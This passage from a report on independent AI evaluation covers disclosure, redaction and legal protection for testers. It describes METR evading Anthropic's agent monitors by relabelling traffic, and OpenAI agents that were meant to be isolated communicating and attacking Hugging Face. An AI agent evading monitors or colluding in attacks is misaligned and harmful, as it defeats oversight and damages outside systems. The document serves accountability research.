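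Rules on security and record-keeping also affect publication. Charnock and colleagues list restrictions on taking copies offsite and rules on who keeps the evaluator's notes, including *escrow*, in which a third party holds them. These may make developers more willing to open their systems to evaluators, but an evaluator that had to leave its notes onsite will struggle to defend a disputed statement months later. The contract can also protect evaluators from lawsuits over good-faith work, settle what happens if a court demands their records, and preserve any whistleblowing rights they have.

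### What each level of disclosure tells the public

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group GovAI, distinguish four levels of public disclosure. The choice of level can greatly change what readers learn. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR found that the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so it bypassed the monitors completely. The table shows what readers would have learned about this finding at each level.

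| Level of disclosure | What the public would have learned | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that METR had visited | No outside pressure to fix the flaw |
| Statement that a review occurred | METR examined Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 | Readers may take the visit as proof that the monitoring works |
| Summary report | Agents could evade the monitors; what access METR had and what it recommended | Readers can't judge the evidence |
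| Detailed report | How the relabelling worked, how METR tested it and what it left unresolved | More sensitive text to review, and possible help to attackers |

The public learns about a bad finding only through a summary or a detailed report. If a developer uses an exit clause, the public learns only that a review occurred. Readers who know about the clause would take this as a sign of a bad finding, and they would often be right. But they would also suspect a developer that had never planned to publish more. The evaluator could prevent this confusion by announcing the intended level of disclosure before the work begins.

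Summaries can cause disputes about what to leave out. For example, a developer might want to omit a near miss because it caused no harm, even though it revealed an important weakness. A detailed report leaves less room for such disputes but takes longer to review. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. They also recommend that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt, how it plans to do so, and why it rejected any important ones.

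### METR's report on GPT-5 and its report on four companies

OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on its model GPT-5 before publication. In an online forum comment, Sato, of METR, listed what the two organizations had removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI. He said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as a robust form of oversight.

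Sato's list is useful because it shows readers what kinds of material are missing. The reasoning extracts matter most because a model's written reasoning can show why it behaved as it did, and a reader who sees only a short extract can't tell whether the rest supports the same explanation. OpenAI's review of METR's later post on GPT-5.6 Sol amounted to a right of approval.

METR got better terms for a report it published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read non-public evidence about the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside a company. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report.

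METR sent the companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* one week before the planned publication date. It told them that it was giving notice, not asking for approval, though it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. A week is a short time to check a report's facts, but the companies had already seen their private reports, which served much the same purpose as GAO's exit conference.

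These terms still gave the companies some influence over the text. Any of them could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, so METR had to consider how each might react to a harsh passage. Each could also require METR to redact or anonymise non-public information about it. If METR had written, without naming the company, that one of the four had never tested its monitors, readers would also have suspected the three that had.

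METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. It acknowledged that some interesting details supporting its main claims were missing without a note, so readers knew these gaps existed but could not tell where they were.

### The Hugging Face investigation

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

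The investigators planned to visit OpenAI from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, so OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then gave them a fuller set of transcripts during a third visit on 15 and 16 August, and the public report appeared ten days later.

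The third visit corrected at least one misunderstanding. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, meant a phase of one of the agents' joint projects. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had coordinated much of the work. If the investigators had published after two days, they might have misidentified the organiser of the agents' projects. This is a good reason to let a developer see a draft, and to let evaluators return when the draft shows that they lack evidence.

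OpenAI set the investigation period, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its plans to fix the problem. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents had done, but not assess how well OpenAI had responded. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

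The contract let METR and Redwood give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. This was a sensible response to the limit, because readers could still follow the agents' reasoning and tell which words were the agents' own.

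METR also made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Such edits are harder to assess than a redaction. For example, moving the figure of 700 attacking agents from the first page to the twentieth would remove no information, but it would give many readers a milder impression. While editing, the investigators were wary of deterring future invitations.

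| | GPT-5, 2025 | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Hugging Face, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's power over the report | Review before publication, with redactions | Approval of non-public evidence, and a right to withdraw | Redaction of any non-public information beyond the scope and terms |
| Examples of what came out | Checklist details, longer reasoning extracts | Supporting details, some without a note | Most raw reasoning extracts, some quantities |
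| METR's account of the effect | None on conclusions or tone | Noted only redactions it judged highly relevant | Nothing important removed, except where noted |

Critics objected to the terms more than to the findings. Charnock and colleagues consider the detailed account of methods and limits a useful precedent, but they want clearer commitments about what evaluators will disclose and a guarantee that developers can't block findings. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made a more general criticism, telling Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for access.

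The published findings are embarrassing enough to show that OpenAI did not use its powers to suppress everything unfavorable. But suppressing the report would have gained OpenAI little, because the attack was already public and the company had discussed related events at the Black Hat security conference. A finding that nobody outside the company had heard of would better show whether OpenAI would use the same terms to suppress bad results.

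### The dispute over editorial control

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". As Charnock and colleagues describe his proposal, the developer could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators similar access, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

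The exception for commercially sensitive information is the hardest to keep narrow. A letter from a company's lawyers is easy to recognise, but a company could call almost any bad result commercially sensitive because it could worry customers or investors. Anthropic had more reason to care how investors would read a report because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The ban on removing unfavourable findings guards against this only if the evaluator can contest a redaction.

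The AI Evaluator Forum set out minimum conditions for embedded assessments. Drawing on these, Charnock and colleagues ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the result. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter containing evaluators' minimum conditions, according to Reuters. The letter also asked for broad access and protection from retaliation. At the end of September the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

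The terms sought in private negotiations were less generous than the public promises. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Reuters did not name these people.

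Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

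Both answers and Reuters' account could all be true. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI could give up approval of the full text and still remove much of the evidence if its contracts defined confidential information broadly. Anthropic's reason for treating new firms differently has some merit, since those firms may not know which technical details are sensitive. But the public also knows least about them, and might never hear of an unfavourable first report if Anthropic blocked it.

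### What the companies agreed to

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. The next day Anthropic announced a system with three tiers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the tiers as follows:

- Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
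- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- METR, in the third, has access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those of the second tier.

Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, so readers can learn of a dispute even if METR loses it. A contract could also name an arbitrator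 to settle such disputes.

Anthropic placed SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the first tier. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. This arrangement gives an inexperienced evaluator a way to earn trust, but it also makes SecureBio's future rights depend on the company whose work it is reviewing. A critical review could keep SecureBio from gaining more access and wider rights, or SecureBio might fear that it would.

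OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes Apollo's terms in the most detail. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

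Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for a week. Apollo could report this if OpenAI confirmed it, or if the system's logs showed the gap. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule sensibly guards against errors by employees who misremember or know only part of what happened. But it gives OpenAI the most control over facts that nobody wrote down, which interviews are best at uncovering.

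The other agreements are narrower. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than the broad survey METR had proposed.

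The thezvi newsletter welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements gave them far less access than Altman had promised. The evaluators would not be able to read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four assessments would check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected that the arrangement made it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted.

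The dismissals may discourage staff from speaking to evaluators. OpenAI said it fired the three employees for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an employee who has heard both accounts may say less in an interview, and a right to publish would not give the evaluator the missing information.

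### Trade secrets, security and the evaluator's credibility

Anthropic made its best case for redaction after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR had studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

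METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging. He added that it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR had described. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

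This is a serious argument, because the details that would let a reader verify the finding might also let a competitor copy the methods. It is weaker for the size of the speed-up, which would help a rival much less than a description of how Anthropic trains its models could. Yet Chan and Huamani report that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the speed-up.

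McCandlish described the assessment as separate from the embedded evaluations, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. The redactions are therefore not evidence of how the narrower categories in the October agreement will work.

Developers also worry about security. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies feared embedded evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Evaluators can also be hacked. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its infrastructure, although it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. These risks justify strict rules on what information evaluators can take with them. They are a much weaker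 reason to give a developer control over a report's conclusions, since the developer sees the text before anyone outside does.

Finally, a developer that can't limit the damage may decide not to invite anyone. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. A company's lawyers might reasonably object to helping outsiders document more of them. But Amodei and Altman had both publicly promised to host evaluators, and breaking that promise would be embarrassing. Evaluators who negotiated after September 2026 could therefore hold out for better terms than earlier ones.

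The evaluators' main argument is that a developer gains little from a report the public doesn't believe. Marc Warner, who runs the AI firm Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. If a developer can remove whatever it likes from a report, a favourable one is hardly more convincing than the developer's own press release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for inviting evaluators. The company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

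Even a well-funded evaluator depends on the developer for evidence. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. A well-funded evaluator could have paid for the computing itself, but only OpenAI could supply the transcripts.

### Whether a redaction statement is enough

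METR opened the Hugging Face report by stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Readers can place some weight on this because METR does not always give the same assurance. In November it stated that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

An evaluator's statement that nothing important was redacted can be honest and still mislead readers who want to know something the evaluator wasn't asking. Suppose an evaluator stages 100 attacks on a developer's monitor, which catches 90, and the developer redacts the description of the ten it missed. The evaluator can honestly say that nothing important is missing, because its conclusion that the monitor catches 90% of the attacks doesn't depend on that description. But if all ten attacks used the same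 trick, an attacker who knew it would get through every time. A company relying on the monitor would care more about that than about the 90% figure.

The statement also covers only what the developer removed from the report. After their first two days at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could have published with a statement that nothing had been removed, even though they did not yet have the fuller set of transcripts. Evaluators can also list the evidence they asked for but did not receive, though neither the list nor the statement would reveal softer wording.

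When the statement is not clean, readers know that they are missing something but still can't check the conclusion. METR's November assessment found no bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. That finding could matter a great deal to anyone deciding how fast to regulate AI, but thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR's table shows readers what kind of evidence they lack. Somebody else, such as a regulator or a second evaluator that Anthropic had not chosen, would have to see the evidence itself to check the conclusion.

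An evaluator with the right to disagree in public can correct a misleading impression even when the evidence stays secret. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was accurate,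 since 1.97 is less than two, but readers could not have known how close the figure was unless someone who had read both versions told them.

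## Testing without the developer's permission

Academics, journalists and consumer groups often test products as ordinary customers, and people who score companies on their published documents may not need an account. None of them has to show the developer a draft, but the developer can close their accounts, claim that they broke its terms of service, or sue them for *defamation* (publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation).

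### Licences that forbid benchmarks

Software companies restricted testing by customers long before chatbots existed. In 1983 David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin compared several database programs by name. Oracle's program did badly, and its chief executive, Larry Ellison, reportedly asked the university to dismiss DeWitt. Oracle then added a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies copied this *DeWitt clause*. Because of it, researchers who compare commercial databases still often use labels such as "System X" instead of product names.

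New York challenged a clause of this kind after *Network World*, a trade magazine, reviewed six firewall programs in 1999. Network Associates, which made one of them, objected to the review of its product and cited a term that banned customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without consent. The state's attorney general sued, and in January 2003 a New York court ruled against the company. The company had presented the ban among "rules and regulations", which could mislead customers into thinking that the government had imposed it. The ruling rested on this deceptive wording, so a company that labels its clause honestly could argue that the ruling doesn't apply.

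A contract term for Google's Spanner database imposed more conditions. According to *DeWitt Clause*, a post on Google's developer forum, customers could run benchmarks but needed Google's written consent to publish the results. They also had to give Google enough information to repeat the test, and let Google test the customers' own products and publish those results. Sharing enough detail to repeat a test would improve most evaluations, but the consent requirement is harder to defend because Google could block publication of sound tests as well as bad ones.

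The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments of what they buy. It protects a journalist with a personal account better than a university laboratory that signed up as an organisation. It covers only what people publish, so a developer can still restrict how they test.

### What AI developers' terms restrict

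xAI's *Terms of Service* of June 2025 went further than a DeWitt clause. They forbade business customers to use tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services". Read literally, this would have stopped a hospital from comparing xAI's Grok with a rival model, even if it kept the result private.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) now govern business use of Grok. The October version's general restrictions don't mention benchmarks, but they incorporate a separate acceptable use policy that testers must also follow. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, likewise incorporate a usage policy. The table compares the main terms of both with those of OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, which OpenAI has since revised.

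| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 | SpaceXSI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark ban in the main restrictions | None | None | None |
| Restrictions that could affect a tester | No reverse engineering | No reverse engineering or bypassing of safety measures | Compliance with the acceptable use policy |
| Warning before suspension | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Reasonable efforts to notify first, but not required in every case | Usually at least two business days to fix the problem |
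| Ending the contract without a breach | 30 days' notice | No such right in the termination clause | 30 days' notice and a refund of unused fees |

The ban on bypassing safety measures matters most to safety researchers, who often have to attempt it. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching its guardrails. The paper concluded that research on how easily users can breach guardrails would be prohibited, even though outsiders need it to understand a system's weaknesses. OpenAI also required its approval for national-security uses, but the paper found no direct link for requesting a review.

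Other restrictions depend on how the tester connects to the system. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid automatic extraction of output, so a script that sends 100 requests to ChatGPT's website would probably breach them. The tester could use the programming interface for businesses instead, but that interface may not reproduce the settings that ordinary users get. The tester would then have to explain why the result might not describe the consumer product.

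A clause written for another purpose can also restrict publication. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement barred each side from putting the other's name on its "websites, media, or marketing materials" without written permission. The clause, headed "No Publicity", was presumably meant to stop false endorsements, but read literally it would also stop a business customer from publishing a named result about OpenAI on its own website. Anthropic's terms place no equivalent ban on customers and give them ownership of the model's answers, which makes it easier to publish transcripts.

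A developer would usually gain little money by suing over a breach. Anthropic's terms generally limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude claims for lost profits and lost goodwill. An evaluator that had spent $400 in that period could owe Anthropic at most $400, although Anthropic could still ask a court to order it to stop. The limit doesn't apply where the evaluator must cover a third party's claim against Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar limit on total liability, but it allowed claims for indirect losses if a customer broke the restrictions. The limit also didn't apply to wilful misconduct, so it probably wouldn't protect a researcher who had deliberately bypassed a safety measure.

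Losing the account is the more practical threat. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats the freedom to publish, the ability to repeat tests and the means to continue over time as separate conditions of independence. An evaluator whose account has been closed can still publish but can no longer repeat its tests or continue them over time. If Larkspur's developer complained that the tester had used the wrong setting, the tester could publish that complaint but could not rerun the 100 requests to check whether it was right.

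### The safe harbour proposed in 2024

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking developers for a safe harbour. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues explained the proposal in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. They asked developers to promise voluntarily that they would neither sue researchers nor close their accounts, because a developer that made only one of these promises could still take the other action.

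The legal promise is that a developer would not sue researchers for good-faith testing. The main US laws at issue are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits hacking, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted material. The technical promise is that the developer would not suspend researchers' accounts or slow their access. In return, researchers would obey the law, protect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service and follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws.

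The proposal's main argument is that current terms deter researchers rather than fraudsters. A fraudster ignores the terms and opens another account when the first one closes, while a university researcher who also uses their account for other work has more to lose. The proposal would therefore cover any flaw that a system's output can reveal, including bias and harmful answers, as well as traditional security holes.

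The obvious objection is that fraudsters would claim to be researchers. Courts can manage this in lawsuits because they can examine afterwards what someone did with the answers. Account suspension is harder because automated monitors have to act at once. Larkspur's evaluator asked for a forged invoice, just as a fraudster would, and a monitor that ignored such requests would miss real fraudsters too. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest reviewing some researchers in advance or reviewing disputed suspensions afterwards, with help from independent third parties. A quick review after suspension would help more people, because journalists wouldn't all have to join an approved programme first.

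*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports protecting outside testers partly because thousands of them are willing to test AI systems, far more than any developer could hire. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that developers needn't wait for legislation and could publish explicit permission to test, provide a channel for reporting many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard research addendum to developers' terms of use, covering sensitive work that has ethical oversight. This would suit universities better than newspapers, which seldom have ethics boards.

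### What companies have adopted

Companies began responding before the letter was published. OpenAI extended its protection for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its interface, provided that researchers reported vulnerabilities properly, but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Researchers can't rely much on such a promise, because the company whose product failed the test decides whether it applies.

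A February 2025 brief from Stanford HAI reports that the paper behind the proposal reviewed seven large developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. The brief adds that companies often obstruct safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending researchers who report flaws. It is harder to establish how often this happens, because researchers who quietly choose another topic leave few examples of discouraged research. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said that real examples would help in arguing for legal protection.

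In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for flaws in their systems, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A business that adopts it promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, to give them limited exemptions from its terms, and to support them if someone else pursues a claim over authorised work. HackerOne listed Anthropic as a customer but did not name it as an adopter of the framework.

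HackerOne's guidance covers attempts to bypass safeguards and tests of unintended outputs. Under it, the business and the researcher should try to agree on whether the work was in good faith, and look to common research practice if they can't, so the decision isn't left to the business alone. The business may not withdraw protection retroactively from work that qualified. But businesses have to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research is on by default in new programmes. The AI version also covers only systems that the adopting business owns or controls. If Larkspur's developer had adopted it but built Larkspur on another company's model, the evaluator could still have trouble with that company.

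Researchers who want protection may have to accept some control over when they publish. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes a policy in which Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities but asks them to notify the company and coordinate the timing. Coordination is reasonable for a prompt that defeats a safeguard every time, and computer security has long used deadlines to keep it from delaying publication indefinitely. But coordinating the release of a 17% failure rate makes little sense, because the figure gives an attacker nothing to use.

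### What protects a critical result in court

Defamation law applies even to a tester who has broken no terms. In 1970 *Consumer Reports*, the magazine of the American testing organisation Consumers Union, reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of instruments tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued. The trial judge found the sentence false, because the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers, and ruled for Bose.

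In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled for Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher. The trial court had treated Bose as a public figure, which Bose did not contest at the Supreme Court, so the company had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Court held that appeal judges must review the evidence of malice independently, and it found that an inaccurate description of a confusing sound did not prove malice. A less prominent company may not count as a public figure and could then win by proving less.

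The protection is weaker if a tester appears to have arranged the result. In 1988 Consumers Union reported that the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, tipped too easily in a test of sudden steering. Suzuki sued in 1996, claiming that the testers had changed the course until the vehicle tipped. A federal appeals court decided in 2002 that a jury should hear the claim, and the two sides settled in 2004. The case is relevant to AI evaluators, who may reword a request until a system fails. This is a legitimate way to find a weakness, but if an evaluator reports only the wording that caused the failure, as though it were an ordinary test, readers will overestimate how often the system fails. Keeping the other attempts and reporting their number would protect both readers and the evaluator.

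In England, a publisher who relies on truth has to prove it. But under the Defamation Act 2013, a company can sue only if the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. Section 4 also protects a statement on a matter of public interest, even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Section 6 protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific and academic journals, unless the author acted with malice. An evaluator that posts its results on its own website doesn't get Section 6 protection, however good its methods are.

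German courts developed a standard specifically for product tests. In 1975 the Federal Court of Justice decided a case about ski bindings tested by Stiftung Warentest, a consumer foundation set up by the German government. It held that a test should be neutral, expert and objective, where "objective" means that the testers made an honest effort to get the right answer, even if they failed. Testers who meet those conditions have wide discretion over methods and grades, as long as their conclusions are defensible. A manufacturer therefore can't win just by showing that another reasonable method would have given its product a better grade.

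Courts give testers less latitude on factual claims. In 2013 Stiftung Warentest gave a Ritter Sport nut chocolate its lowest grade because the packet described a flavouring as natural and the foundation believed it was artificial. The foundation had inferred this from how manufacturers make the flavouring and had not proved it by chemical analysis. In 2014 a Munich appeal court upheld an order against the foundation's claim. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by inferring from an unusually high score that the developer had trained on the test items, and stating it as fact. Publishing the score and explaining the suspicion would be safer and more accurate.

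### Why a tester should ask for comment anyway

A tester with no duty to consult the developer still has good reasons to do so. In England, the Supreme Court said in *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020) that asking for comment isn't a fixed requirement of the public-interest defence. But failing to ask can help defeat the defence, because courts consider it when judging whether the publisher's belief was reasonable. In Germany, giving the manufacturer a chance to correct a measurement is evidence that the tester made an honest effort to get it right. Before publication, Stiftung Warentest sends manufacturers the main measurements of their own products, but not the grades.

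In the United States, failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, but deliberately avoiding the truth can help prove it. Asking for comment makes it harder to show that an evaluator avoided the truth, but it also obliges the evaluator to deal with the answer. If Larkspur's developer had emailed the evaluator the five misgraded refusals before publication, and the evaluator had ignored them and published 17%, that email would have been the best evidence against the evaluator. A general denial is much weaker evidence, because most companies deny unfavourable results.

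A tester could keep the request narrow by sending the developer the version and settings it used, the main figures and a few examples, and asking for factual corrections by a fixed date. It needn't send its conclusions or promise to wait for a reply. The developer might use the warning to fix only the examples it was sent or to threaten a lawsuit, so the tester should save complete, dated transcripts before sending anything.

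### The study of legal research tools

Lawyers use AI research tools to find cases and statutes, and a judge can penalize a lawyer who cites an invented case. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations (a *hallucination* is false or unsupported output from a language model). Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in May 2024.

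The researchers wrote 202 questions and registered their plan in advance. Some questions asked about general legal doctrine, some about particular jurisdictions or recent changes, and some contained a false premise, such as a ruling that no court had made. The researchers read the answers and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. They classed refusals and answers without proper support as incomplete, so that a tool wasn't marked as hallucinating when it had only failed to give a useful answer.

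The first version covered Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, with the general model GPT-4 for comparison. The researchers had wanted to test AI-Assisted Research in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' main database of cases and statutes, but the company refused them access. Practical Law is a collection of guides and template documents written by lawyers, so its AI tool had much less case law to draw on. Both legal products hallucinated on about 17% of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

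Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product for these questions. This was a fair complaint about the comparison, especially the incomplete answers, but the company had caused the problem by refusing access. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, wrote that AI-Assisted Research had been about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers used it. The company then gave the researchers access, and they published new results within about two weeks of the first release.

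| Tool | Accurate answers | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 43% |

Thomson Reuters said the researchers should have tested Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, the product they had tested first. With 202 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the hallucination rate is about 27% to 40% for Westlaw and 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But Westlaw's tool also answered far more of these questions correctly than Ask Practical Law AI did, which the hallucination rates alone don't show. That higher accuracy supports the company's point that the first product was a poor fit.

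Thomson Reuters's figure of 90% and the study's 42% don't necessarily contradict each other. The company measured performance on questions like those customers ask, while the researchers deliberately included difficult ones, such as questions with false premises. The researchers also didn't give incomplete answers full credit, so the same answer might pass one test and fail the other. Lawyers could have learned more from the dispute if Thomson Reuters had published its questions and grading rules.

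A vendor that refuses access can therefore still end up in a named result, based on whatever product the tester can get. The tester should report the refusal beside the result, so readers know why the comparison is incomplete. If vendors saw the list of products before publication, they could raise an objection like this one while the tester could still act on it. In this case, a corrected comparison soon replaced the first, but many lawyers had already read that Thomson Reuters' tool hallucinated on 17% of questions without learning which tool had been tested.

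### Contesting a transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about their models and business practices. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run it and award up to one point for each of 100 indicators. They don't need to bypass any safeguards, because they are checking whether the developer has made certain information public.

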